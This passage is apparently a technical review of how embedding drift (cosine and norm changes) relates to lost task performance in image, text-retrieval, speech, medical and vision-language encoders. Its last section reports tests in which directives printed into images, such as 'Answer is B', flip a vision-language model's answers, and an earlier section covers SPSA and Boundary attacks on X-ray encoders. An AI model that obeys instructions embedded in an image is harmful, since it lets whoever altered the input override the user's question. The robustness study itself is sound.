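Restoring the cosine did not always restore accuracy. In tests on 512 images per corruption, NEO raised average accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2% for reduced contrast, but only from 57.0% to 57.7% for Gaussian noise, even though removing the shared shift raised the cosine by 0.93. If the accuracy and cosine tests used the same severity, the classifier was right on more than half of the noisy images before the correction, although their embeddings pointed, on average, away from the clean ones.

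Such a shift can have little effect on a linear classifier's predictions, no matter how far the cosine similarity falls, if it changes the scores of all classes by nearly the same amount. The shift caused by reduced contrast presumably raised the scores of some classes relative to others.

### What the norm may reflect in a classifier

For a classifier that turns scores into probabilities with softmax, a longer embedding means a more confident prediction. Tian, Yung and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, argue that ordinary training makes this confidence unreliable on corrupted inputs. Once the network classifies most training images correctly, training can reduce the loss further by lengthening all their embeddings. If the correct class scores 2 and its rival scores 1, the loss is 0.31. Doubling the embedding's length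 doubles both scores and reduces the loss to 0.13. Training therefore favours long vectors for easy and hard images alike. A corrupted image may then also get a long vector, and so a confident prediction that may be wrong.

In their training runs, calibration worsened while the norm was growing and the angles were changing slowly. Calibration here means the match between confidence and accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To make the norm more sensitive to the input, Tian and colleagues write it as the sum of a part that depends on the input and a constant shared by all inputs:

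‖e‖ = ‖Δe‖ + C.

One method trains a network whose scores use (‖Δe‖ + β) / α in place of the norm, where α and β are learned constants. Because β can supply the length that reduces the loss on every image, ‖Δe‖ can vary with the input. After training, the method lowers β using clean validation images, then reduces its contribution further for inputs with a small ‖Δe‖. Images unlike the training data got shorter vectors than ordinary images.

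On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method had an expected calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) of 0.067, compared with 0.153 for an ordinary network of the same type. Accuracy was similar, at 74.9% and 72.9%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a more sensitive norm, because the method also adjusts β after training and the figures for the ordinary network come from an earlier paper. The results do suggest that the training loss can cause the norm to stay stable under corruption, and that a stable norm therefore indicates little about how badly the corruption damaged the image.

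Some face recognition methods link an embedding's norm to image quality. MagFace (Meng et al., 2021) trains a network with a loss that rewards long embeddings and applies a larger angular margin to them. Faces that the network recognises easily can meet the larger margin, so they get longer vectors than blurred or partly hidden faces. Users can therefore read the norm as a quality score. AdaFace (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) instead uses the norm that arises during training as a rough proxy for image quality. It gives hard examples more weight when the norm suggests a clear image and less when it suggests an image too poor to recognise. MagFace is designed to shorten the embedding of a blurred face, but the same shortening in an encoder trained with a different loss would need a separate explanation.

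### When length helps retrieval

Later work has asked whether length can also carry information about relevance. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, trained text-search models with four scores. For a query q and a document d at an angle θ, these were

- cos θ, which ignores both lengths;
- ‖d‖ cos θ, which uses only the document's length;
- ‖q‖ cos θ, which uses only the query's length;
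- ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, the ordinary dot product.

They fine-tuned several encoders on 82,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and measured NDCG@10, a score out of 100 for the ranking of the first ten results. With Contriever, an encoder already trained for search, using document length raised the score from 7.4 to 12.7 on BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to documents requires reasoning. The score rose less on BEIR, a broad set of search tasks (41.0 to 44.0), and least on TREC-DL, which resembles the training data (57.0 to 57.5).

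Keeping the trained model and changing only the score is a better test of whether vector length itself matters. The Contriever model trained with document vector length averaged 33.4 when the ranking used that length and 27.3 when it used cosine alone, so the length carried information about relevance in this model. Feng and Watanabe also found a larger benefit on datasets where relevant and irrelevant documents differed more in length, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.68 for two encoders.

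In such a system, a perturbation can lower a document's rank without changing its vector's direction. Suppose two document vectors have length 10 and cosines of 0.80 and 0.75 with the query, so their scores are 8.0 and 7.5. If a perturbation shortens the first vector by 10% but leaves its direction unchanged, the first document's score falls to 7.2, below the second's.

The benefit depends on how the encoder was pretrained. E5 is a text encoder whose last step scales every embedding to length 1. Feng and Watanabe removed that step and fine-tuned E5 with the dot product. On a small validation set of about 10,000 passages, this version scored 94.4, slightly higher than a version fine-tuned with cosine (94.0). On TREC-DL, where a system searches about 8.8 million passages, it scored only 25.4, compared with 63.1 for the cosine version and 32.5 for E5 without fine-tuning. Feng and Watanabe attribute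 the low score to pretraining with normalised vectors. Training on six times as much data raised the dot-product score to 40.6, still far below cosine.

The validation set may have hidden the problem because every passage in it was relevant to some query. A full collection also contains millions of passages unlike those in the fine-tuning data, and their vectors may have more or less arbitrary lengths. A few very long vectors could rank high for many queries. This explanation is untested, but it would account for the gap between the two results. That gap contradicts Feng and Watanabe's general statement that the small and full tests rank the methods alike.

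An encoder trained from the start with a score that uses length may still learn lengths that add little to direction. *PACE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared cosine and dot-product training for encoders that handle both text and images. Dot-product training gave worse results, and its loss spiked repeatedly late in training. In a two-dimensional projection of 5,000 embeddings scaled to length 1, vectors with similar original lengths lay near each other after dot-product training, whereas different lengths were mixed together after cosine training. This suggests that length under dot-product training partly repeated information already in the direction, though the evidence is a visual impression from one projection. To address these problems, *PACE* trains with cosine first and switches to the dot product later.

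### When the loss leaves length free

Many encoders learn only from cosines. CLIP's training, for example, raises the cosine between an image and its own caption relative to the cosines with other captions. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, prove that such a loss cannot determine the lengths of the embeddings. If f(x) is the embedding of an image and λ(x) is any positive number, which may differ from image to image, then

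cos(λ(x) f(x), g(y)) = cos(f(x), g(y))

for every caption embedding g(y). All the cosines stay the same, so the loss does too. In a numerical check, they multiplied every embedding in a random batch by its own random factor, which raised the standard deviation of the lengths from 0.67 to 140.4. The loss was 35.766749 before and after. They also prove that, under a mild condition, an encoder can have any distribution of lengths at all without affecting the loss.

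A norm change in CLIP is weak evidence of damage, because two encoders could fit the training data equally well even if one halved the length of every blurred image's embedding and the other doubled it.

The gradient gives the same result from another angle. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of a cosine loss with respect to an embedding q is always at right angles to q:

q · ∇L = 0.

To a first approximation, training only rotates the embedding, but a step of finite size also lengthens it slightly. For example, moving (3, 4, 0) by 1 at right angles gives (2.2, 4.6, 0), which increases the length from 5 to 5.10. In practice, training updates weights that all inputs share, so a change made for one image can also alter the length of another image's embedding. Lengths may therefore follow a regular pattern even though the loss does not directly reward one.

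Ahnouch and Elaachak found that unusual images tended to have shorter embeddings. They passed 5,000 photographs through four versions of CLIP, the related encoder SigLIP, and DINOv2, and measured how unusual each image was by the cosine distance from its embedding to its 20 nearest neighbours. The correlation between this distance and embedding length ranged from −0.66 to −0.09 across encoders. In one version of CLIP, length also had a correlation of 0.86 with an image's average cosine similarity to the rest of the collection. Length therefore carries information about how typical an image is, but in that encoder the embedding's direction already provides most of the same information.

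Whitening the embeddings reverses the pattern. After whitening, unusual images have long vectors, with an average correlation of 0.80 between length and distance from neighbours. Whitening stretches the embeddings along directions in which ordinary images hardly differ, and unusual images have more of their length in those directions. A report that a perturbation "increased the norm" can therefore mean opposite things depending on whether the embeddings were whitened first.

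The raw norm is also a poor guide to whether an image comes from an unfamiliar source. Ahnouch and Elaachak treated one dataset as normal and tested whether a high norm identified images from five others. For one version of CLIP, the AUROC was 0.159 with COCO's everyday scenes as the normal dataset and 0.769 with CIFAR-100's small photographs. The unfamiliar images therefore tended to have shorter vectors than the normal ones in the first case and longer vectors in the second. The study compared different datasets rather than clean and perturbed versions of the same images, but it shows that what a short vector indicates can depend on the dataset, even within one encoder.

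Encoders also differ in which images they give long vectors. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.18 for raw length and 0.62 for whitened length. If raw length measured a general property such as image quality, its correlation should be much higher. Even with the same architecture, three versions of CLIP trained with different recipes differed clearly in how much their vector lengths varied.

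Using CLIP's raw vector lengths can make image retrieval less accurate. Feng and Watanabe found almost no difference in length between relevant and irrelevant items in CLIP. When they ranked images for a caption by dot product instead of cosine similarity, the correct image came first in 25.8% of cases, down from 30.5%.

### Telling evidence from accident

How to read a change in the norm depends first on what training and the readout do with length.

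| Treatment of length | Example | What a norm change suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loss ties length to ease of recognition | MagFace | The input has become easier or harder to recognise |
| Softmax turns length into confidence | ViT-Base | Confidence may change, whether or not the prediction is right |
| The search score uses document length | Fine-tuned Contriever | The document may move up or down in the ranking |
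| The loss and the readout use only cosine | CLIP | Nothing about the output, and perhaps something about typicality |
| The encoder ends in layer normalisation | DINOv2 | Mostly a change of direction |

After layer normalisation, vector lengths differ only because of the learned scale and shift. Without a learned shift, a vector's direction determines its length, so the ratio of two lengths adds no information beyond the two directions. With a shift, direction may not fully determine length, but lengths still stay within a narrow range. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's measurements, the standard deviation of vector lengths was 2.0% of the mean for DINOv2, compared with 4.4% to 5.3% for CLIP and 7.1% for SigLIP.

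These figures also give a scale for judging a norm ratio. A 5% increase in length is 2.5 standard deviations of the natural variation in DINOv2, about one in CLIP and 0.7 in SigLIP, so it would be unusual in DINOv2 but unremarkable in SigLIP. A change that is large relative to this spread shows that the perturbation affected length, but not that the effect matters.

Whether it matters to a given readout is easy to test. Rescale the perturbed embedding to its clean length,

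e″ = e′ ‖e‖ / ‖e′‖,

and run the readout again. If the original decision returns, the change in length was necessary for the error. For the doubled toy embedding, for instance, rescaling brings the score e₁ + e₂ − 10 back from 4 to −3. If the wrong decision persists, the change of direction was enough to cause it. This test needs no labels, only a clean and a perturbed version of each input and access to the readout. In a system that normalises its embeddings it will never change anything.

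Where the readout ignores length, a change in norm could still be a useful warning of errors. Testing this would require predicting errors from the cosine alone and from the cosine and norm ratio together, then comparing the two sets of predictions on new inputs. The 0.86 correlation in CLIP is a reason to expect a small gain from adding the norm ratio. For some perturbations the ratio can add almost nothing, since David and colleagues found that typing errors left the norms they studied nearly unchanged.

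### Movement across tokens and layers

Some researchers apply L2 distance and cosine to vectors from a single run of a model, without any perturbation. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far a language model's internal vector moves from one generated token to the next and from one layer to the next, to see whether this movement predicts a correct answer. Their models included five reasoning models, which are trained to write out long solutions before answering, and two models without that training.

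In the reasoning models, L2 movement between tokens seemed to predict correctness much better than cosine did. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.82 with L2 and 0.16 with cosine. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signal lies mainly in the magnitude of the movement rather than its direction.

Much of this difference arises because L2 distance rises when a vector moves further, whereas cosine similarity falls. An AUROC of 0.16 is well below chance, so low cosine similarity predicted correct answers. Using cosine distance instead gives an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than L2. With this change, the two measures are within 0.02 of each other on GSM8K in all five reasoning models. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, L2 is still ahead by up to 0.07.

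The two other models show the opposite association. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.33 with L2 and 0.67 with cosine similarity, so correct answers were associated with less movement by either measure. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether more movement accompanies right or wrong answers, which gives little support to the idea that length matters in reasoning models and direction in the others. L2 distance reflects changes in both length and direction, so separating them would also require the norm ratio.

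## Experiments that compare drift with loss of task performance

To test whether drift predicts errors, researchers train a readout on clean data and then keep both the encoder and the readout fixed. They perturb the test inputs and record the cosine drift and the task score at each of several strengths. The loss of task performance is the clean score minus the perturbed score, or the rise in the error rate.

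Experiments can correlate drift with loss of task performance across different perturbations at one strength, different strengths of one perturbation, or individual inputs, and the result depends on which they compare. Comparing strengths nearly always produces a correlation, because more noise moves the embedding further and causes more errors. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, measured how an image's embedding moves from layer to layer. In every image encoder they tested, this movement separated clean from corrupted images more clearly as the corruption became more severe.

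Drift may not identify the most harmful perturbation, even where it predicts accuracy well. Liu and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between drift and accuracy. They report that defocus blur caused both the most drift in their largest CLIP transformer and the largest fall in its ImageNet accuracy, but their own figures show that accuracy fell more under glass blur (9.4 points) than under defocus blur (8.3).

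### Eight speech encoders and four tasks

Kovalev and Manocha separated the type of perturbation from its strength and its position in the input. They tested eight speech encoders: two versions of HuBERT, three of WavLM, one of wav2vec 2.0 and two of Whisper. They trained readouts on clean audio for four tasks:

- recognising the intent of a spoken command, scored by accuracy;
- recognising a speaker's emotion, also scored by accuracy;
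- deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, scored by the error rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common;
- transcribing speech, scored by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the number spoken.

The task tests added white noise or one of six recorded sounds. Church bells, a hand saw, sheep and insects are dense sounds, active more than 60% of the time, while a ticking clock and breaking glass are sparse. Each sound was added throughout the recording, only during speech, or only during pauses.

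They set the loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 20 log₁₀(speech amplitude / added amplitude),

so at 20 dB the added sound has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, and a higher SNR means a quieter sound. They measured the added amplitude only while the sound was active. A clock tick and white noise at 20 dB are therefore equally loud when present, but the tick adds much less energy in total.

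### A scale built from repeated takes

Drift in this study is the cosine distance between last-layer embeddings averaged over frames. To judge its size, Kovalev and Manocha used recordings of 24 actors who spoke the same sentences several times, with different emotions and intensities. They compared recordings only when the same actor spoke the same sentence, and computed two reference distances for each encoder.

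The repeat-take distance L is the smallest average distance between takes with the same delivery, and it always came from neutral speech. The delivery distance U is the largest average distance between two deliveries, one of which was always strongly fearful speech. Drift was divided by L. On this scale, U was between 6.5 and 8.2, depending on the encoder, so a drift of 3 is three times the average distance between neutral takes but less than half the average distance between the two most different deliveries.

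Very quiet sounds caused enough drift to reach L, the lower end of the scale. In the five HuBERT and WavLM encoders, continuous white noise, pink noise or a chord in the pauses caused as much drift as a repeated take while 24 to 34 dB below the recording's estimated background noise. For Whisper, the margin was 4 to 18 dB. Such quiet sounds reached L partly because it is the smallest of several averages, although using calm speech instead of neutral speech hardly changed the margins.

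The eighth encoder, wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust, gave last-layer distances about a thousand times smaller than the other encoders did. A large vector shared by all its embeddings would have this effect. Dividing by L should cancel a constant factor, but Kovalev and Manocha found that the points where drift reached the reference distances were numerically unstable for this encoder. They kept it in the task tests but left it out of the drift summaries and the comparison of speech with pauses, so their evidence about drift comes from the other seven encoders.

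### Sounds added throughout the recording

When the sounds lasted for the whole recording, those that caused more drift usually caused a greater loss of task performance. Kovalev and Manocha ranked the seven sounds by each of several measures of drift and by this loss. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over the four tasks.

| Measure used to rank the sounds | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
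| Share of time the sound is active | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Drift on the task's own recordings | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Drift on the actors' recordings | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| How quiet the sound can be and still reach L | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How quiet the sound can be and still reach U | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Each ranking uses one loudness, so differences in SNR cannot explain the correlations. Drift on the actors' recordings also predicted damage on other recordings fairly well, which suggests that part of the ordering comes from the sounds themselves rather than from a particular dataset.

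However, with only seven sounds, a ranking can contain several mistakes and still reach a correlation of 0.88. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours, for example, gives 0.89. The contrast between dense and sparse sounds may account for much of the remaining agreement. If drift and damage both ranked the two sparse sounds lowest and were otherwise unrelated, the expected correlation would be 0.63. Drift's correlation with damage was higher than that, and higher than the correlation for the share of time the sound was active, but the study has too few sounds to show how well drift ranks dense sounds among themselves.

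### The same sound in speech and in pauses

Moving a sound from the speech to the pauses often increased drift but reduced the loss of task performance. At 30 dB, a sound in the pauses caused more drift than the same sound in the speech for nearly every combination of sound and encoder. Sounds in the speech usually impaired intent recognition, speaker verification and transcription more. At 20 dB, dense sounds raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when placed in the speech and by 0.5 points when placed in the pauses.

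Kovalev and Manocha chose clips whose pauses were 0.44 to 0.52 times as long as the speech, so a continuous sound added to the speech lasted about twice as long as one added to the pauses. This might explain a twofold difference in damage, but hardly an elevenfold one. It also makes the larger drift from sound in the pauses more surprising, since the pauses received less of it.

Pauses are quieter than speech, so a sound of a given loudness stands out more in them. When Kovalev and Manocha measured each sound's loudness relative to the background where it was placed, the difference in drift between pauses and speech shrank. The most tonal sounds still reached L at levels 8 to 12 dB lower in pauses than in speech, but both Whisper encoders were now more sensitive to sounds in speech.

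The mismatch between drift and task performance also depends on loudness. At 40 dB and quieter, the two placements caused different amounts of drift, but average losses were below one point on every task for both. The difference in drift narrowed as the sounds grew louder, and at some levels sounds placed in the speech caused both more drift and larger performance losses than the other placement.

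The effect was weaker for emotion recognition. At 20 dB, sounds during speech did more damage than sounds during pauses in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. Pauses also accounted for less of the drift on these recordings. Pauses may carry information about emotion, which would make noise in them matter more than it does for transcription, but the study did not test this.

Part of the mismatch between drift and loss of task performance comes from measuring drift at a layer that the readout does not use on its own. With white noise in spoken commands, noise in the pauses caused 2.4 times as much drift as noise in the speech at the last layer, but 1.7 times as much at the readout's input. Noise in the speech still reduced task performance more, so measuring drift at the readout's input reduced the mismatch but did not remove it.

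Kovalev and Manocha suggest, but did not test, that noise in pauses moves the embedding mostly at right angles to the readout's weights. Another possibility is that averaging over frames hides what the readout uses. A transcription system works from the sequence of frames, so it can learn to output nothing during a pause even if those frames change greatly. The average, however, gives pause frames the same weight as speech frames. Measuring drift separately in pause frames and speech frames, and comparing each with the word error rate, would help test this second explanation.

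### Chest X-rays under noise, attacks and changes of exposure

*Cracks in Embeddings* reports both cosine similarity and AUROC for four encoders applied to chest X-rays. All four use JEPA, in which a network learns to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. CheXWorld, X-WIN and RadJEPA learned from medical images, and I-JEPA learned from ordinary photographs. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and used 78,468 X-rays to train a linear classifier for 14 diseases and a small network, called the predictor, that adjusts the encoder's embedding. The paper calls its cosine similarity "encoder-level", but the formula compares the predictor's outputs.

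The researchers changed the noise, brightness and contrast of the test images and also ran two attacks. SPSA searches for small image changes that push the embedding as far as possible from the original. The Boundary Attack starts with a large change that alters the prediction, then shrinks that change while keeping the prediction altered. The table gives AUROC on 1,000 test images at the last level of each test.

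| Perturbation | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SPSA | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Brightness × 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Contrast × 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Cosine similarity and AUROC agree for noise and the attacks. I-JEPA's cosine similarity fell to 0.33 under noise, where its AUROC fell by 0.11, and to 0.39 under the Boundary Attack, where its AUROC fell by 0.12. The other three encoders changed little under SPSA and noise.

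For brightness and contrast, cosine was often lowest at the first of the four levels, where it fell to 0.39 for CheXWorld and 0.41 for X-WIN, while AUROC kept falling up to the fourth. The brightness levels multiply pixel values by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.2, and the contrast levels use factors of 0.2, 0.4, 1.8 and 2.5. The first level therefore removes 70% of the brightness or 80% of the contrast. This is a larger proportional change than the last level, so a low cosine is expected there, although the paper calls the first level the mildest. It is still unclear why strong darkening changed the embeddings' direction more than brightening did but reduced AUROC less.

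One possible reason is that darkening adds nearly the same vector to every embedding. That would lower the cosine but shift all the scores for a disease together, leaving AUROC unchanged, as in Varshney's demonstration. Brightening may instead push pale areas to the maximum pixel value and erase detail, which would change the order of the scores. The researchers tested neither possibility. Reporting accuracy at the original threshold beside AUROC would help distinguish them.

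The study is weak evidence about how closely drift tracks loss of task performance, because the classifiers had little performance to lose. CheXWorld's AUROC was only 0.58 on clean images, and guessing would score 0.5. Differences of 0.01 mean little with 1,000 images, and the researchers attribute RadJEPA's small gain under noise to chance.

They also tried to repair the damage by training the predictor and classifier on clean and perturbed images together, with a loss that rewards a high cosine between the two versions. Cosine rose above 0.97 in nearly every case. I-JEPA's AUROC under the Boundary Attack rose to 0.70, measured on a larger test sample, but RadJEPA's AUROC on brightened images was still 0.53. Unless that case was an exception, its cosine was near 1 even though the classifier was barely better than chance. A predictor can produce a high cosine by adding the same large vector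 to every image's embedding, which doesn't improve the diagnosis.

### Equal cosine, unequal damage

A larger set of measurements shows how much accuracy can vary at the same cosine similarity. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) applied ten corruptions at five severities to the images given to a single CLIP encoder. Their classifiers convert each image's embedding into scores for many concepts, then use those scores to assign a class.

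At the highest severity, ranking the ten corruptions by cosine similarity gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. In the published figures for one of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, the rank correlation is 0.92 on ImageNet and 0.87 on CUB, a set of bird photographs. These correlations are similar to those for sounds added throughout a recording. Zhang and colleagues caution that corruptions at the same severity level are not necessarily equally difficult, so differences in strength may contribute to the agreement between cosine similarity and accuracy.

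The next table shows ImageNet results for the same classifier, which is 70% accurate on clean images.

| Corruption | Severity | Cosine similarity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 0.74 | 24% |
| Fog | 5 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 3 | 0.74 | 36% |
| Scattered small occlusions | 5 | 0.75 | 38% |

A cosine of about 0.75 thus went with a loss of 32 to 46 points. The range is wider across datasets. Blanking a regular grid of pixels gave a cosine of 0.81 both on ImageNet at severity 4 and on CIFAR-10 at severity 5, but accuracy fell from 70% to 46% on ImageNet and from 95% to 23% on CIFAR-10. Both tests used the same encoder and kind of corruption, but the images and the readout differed. *Beyond Accuracy* found that the embeddings of encoders trained on satellite images moved less under corruption than those of other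 encoders but lost as much task information.

Zhang and colleagues describe the CLIP embedding as stable in direction because its cosine never fell below 0.59. A cosine of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54°, which is not obviously small. They say the main damage is in the concept scores, where the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images on average, depending on the classifier.

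One of the classifiers also shows that a tiny drift can be harmful. It passes its scores for 2,048 concepts through a softmax, which leaves them nearly equal, with a typical spread of about 0.00001 for each concept. Corruption changed the vector of softmax outputs by less than 0.1% in relative L2 distance. But the next step divides each score by its spread, so a change of 0.00001 becomes a change of about 1. A monitor placed just before that step would register almost no drift while the prediction changed.

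### From perturbation types to a single input

The correlations across sounds compare averages over many recordings. They do not show whether, for one sound at one loudness, the recordings whose embeddings drift more are also the ones with more errors. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the link between the two is exact:

r = r_B √(B_x B_y) + r_W √((1 − B_x)(1 − B_y)).

Here r is the correlation between drift and task loss over all individual inputs, r_B is the correlation between their averages for each perturbation type, and r_W is their correlation among inputs within a type. B_x and B_y are the shares of the variance in drift and in task loss that lie between types. If the averages correlate at 0.85, 30% of each variance lies between types, and drift and task loss are uncorrelated within a type, the correlation over individual inputs is only 0.26.

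Measurements on single recordings give lower correlations. Ogg, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)*, computed the cosine distance between WavLM-Large embeddings of clean and degraded recordings, averaging the last layer over time as Kovalev and Manocha did. The rank correlation between this distance and word error was 0.58, 0.41 and 0.55 on three sets of recordings. These sets mix types and strengths of degradation, which should raise the correlation. On the first set, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted word error just as well, with a correlation of −0.59.

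This study's correlations may be lower because the word errors came from Whisper, which does not use WavLM's embeddings. Short clips may also lower the correlations, because they contain few words and so have coarse error rates that even a perfect indicator of damage could not match exactly.

*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) avoids both problems by using a score computed directly from the embedding. The score is an image's highest cosine similarity with captions describing hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, minus its highest cosine similarity with captions describing a clear road. A positive score counts as detecting a hazard. Richards corrupted 2,000 road scenes in seven ways and compared each image's drift with the change in its score. Drift is the L2 distance between embeddings of length 1,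 which ranks images the same way as cosine distance.

The rank correlation ranged from 0.27 for occlusion to 0.71 for JPEG compression. It was 0.46 for motion blur, which changed the verdict most often, in 24.2% of cases. The score changed a lot only when the embedding had moved noticeably, but it often barely changed even when the embedding had moved just as far. Drift also has no sign, so it can't be used to tell missed hazards from false alarms. Motion blur mostly changed verdicts from hazard to no hazard, while occlusion mostly did the reverse. Richards compares verdicts before and after corruption but doesn't check them against the true content of the scenes, so a changed verdict is not always an error.

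The most direct test is to hold perturbation strength fixed and check whether drift separates the inputs that fail from those that do not. Garg and Beck (2026) did this with language models in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained small transformers to continue number sequences, then blanked or replaced some of the numbers. At a fixed rate of corruption, the cosine between the clean and corrupted vectors at the last position predicted whether the model still answered correctly, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. At the final layer of the larger model, the cosine was about 0.95 for correct answers and 0.40 for failures.

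The result held only partly in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For misspellings, inserted irrelevant sentences and multiple-choice questions, correct and failed cases often had similar cosines. A linear probe trained on the corrupted vectors predicted failure better than cosine did, presumably because it can give more weight to the directions that matter for the answer. Its average AUROC was 0.78 even at the first layer, but that average pools different rates of corruption, so the probe may partly detect how corrupted a prompt is. The probe does not need a clean version of the prompt, but training it requires examples of both successes and failures.

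A high correlation across perturbation types therefore justifies testing or filtering some sounds before others, provided that the encoder, the placement and the range of loudness stay the same. It does not justify trusting or rejecting an individual recording based on how far its embedding moved. Measuring drift requires both a clean and a perturbed version of the recording, so anyone with access to the readout can directly compare its outputs for the two. If the readout is not yet known, drift can at best suggest how likely an error is, and estimating that likelihood requires records of failures on a similar task under the same kind and strength of perturbation.

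## Experiments that compare drift with the distance between unrelated inputs

Because the same cosine distance can be large for one encoder and small for another, researchers often judge drift against the distance between the embeddings of different inputs. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, define an image encoder's sensitivity to a set of transformations as

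sensitivity = (average of ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖) / C,

where g(x) is the embedding of image x. The images x₁ and x₂ show the same object on the same background, and only the transformation differs. C is the average L2 distance between two random images from the dataset. A sensitivity of 0 means that the transformations do not change the embedding at all. A sensitivity of 1 means that they change it as much as switching to a random image does.

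Some studies use such a scale and also record the model's answers. They look for cases where the embedding moves a long way but the answer stays the same, which might indicate an instability that accuracy does not reveal.

### What a ratio of 1 means

The meaning of a ratio depends on the reference inputs. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, score an encoder's invariance to a transformation as

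invariance = (b − d) / b.

Here d is the cosine distance between an image and its own transformed version, and b is the distance between an image and the transformed version of a different, randomly chosen image. Transforming the second image too accounts for changes that the transformation makes to all embeddings alike.

Suppose two clean photographs have the embeddings (4, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 3, 0), and printing the same caption on either one adds 6 to the last coordinate. The cosine distance between the first photograph and its captioned version is 0.36. The two clean photographs are also 0.36 apart, so the drift is 100% of the distance between unrelated inputs. But the captioned version of the second photograph is 0.59 away from the first clean photograph, and the drift is only 61% of that distance. The caption leaves the second and third coordinates unchanged, so a readout can still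 use them to tell the photographs apart. Drift can therefore be as large as the distance between unrelated clean inputs without the embedding losing the information about the original image.

The same drift usually looks larger when the reference inputs are more similar to each other. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) divides L2 distances by the average distance between images from the same ImageNet category, and also reports the average distance between images from any category. Researchers can also match references on a nuisance factor. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) corrects embeddings of a tissue slide using control regions from that slide, and compares the results with those from using control regions from another slide on the same scanner. Because the scanner is the same, the comparison isolates what the slide itself contributes.

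### Shifted, rotated and labelled images

Wani and colleagues obtained most of their results from Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice questions about images from SEEDBench, a set of visual reasoning tests, in four runs of 3,500 images each. They made about 24 altered versions of each image:

- eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other;
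- eight versions with up to 16 pixels of padding or cropping;
- three versions at a reduced scale, two of them with padding;
- two rotations, by 30° in either direction;
- up to three printed directives, such as "Answer is B", each naming an option that the model had not chosen.

For controls, they printed random strings or empty boxes of the same size as the directives. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. They also recorded the final layer's vectors at five points. The next table lists these points with the average cosine similarity and L2 distance to the clean embedding.

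| Where the embedding is read | Sideways shift | Rotation | Printed directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token before the answer, open question | 0.989 / 226 | 0.963 / 458 | 0.866 / 1,027 |
| Last token before the answer, options listed | 0.995 / 104 | 0.976 / 262 | 0.918 / 551 |
| Average over the answer to an open question | 0.980 / 141 | 0.959 / 276 | 0.922 / 465 |
| Average over an answer chosen from the options | 0.994 / 82 | 0.983 / 182 | 0.963 / 310 |
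| Average over a free answer, options listed | 0.991 / 65 | 0.980 / 142 | 0.820 / 484 |

Directives caused the most drift at every point and changed the most answers. They flipped 19.2% of answers, compared with 12.2% for rotation and 6.2% for sideways shifts. Random strings flipped 6.4% and empty boxes 4.3%, so most of the directives' effect comes from their wording.

For 37.6% of images, at least one of the 24 changes flipped the answer. The average flip rate was 7.9%. If flips were independent and equally likely for all images, about 86% of images would have had at least one. Flips were therefore concentrated in a minority of images, presumably those with a small margin.

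Sideways shifts made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, a net loss of 76 in about 28,000 trials. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present in an image, some perturbations made the model less likely to report objects that were absent. These perturbations moved the model towards "No", the answer it nearly always gave when the image was blank.

### How the drift compares with unrelated images

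Wani and colleagues compared drift with the distance between random pairs of images, using the embeddings of free answers. They also report Cohen's d, which measures how well two sets of distances separate:

Cohen's d = (average drift − average distance between unrelated images) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. A large negative value means that drift is nearly always smaller than the distance between unrelated images, and a value near 0 means that the two overlap. In the table, the L2 percentages follow from their published averages.

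| Perturbation | Drift, cosine distance | Drift, L2 distance | Cohen's d, cosine | Cohen's d, L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways shift | 4.1% | 11% | −3.88 | −6.35 |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6% | 12% | −3.77 | −6.08 |
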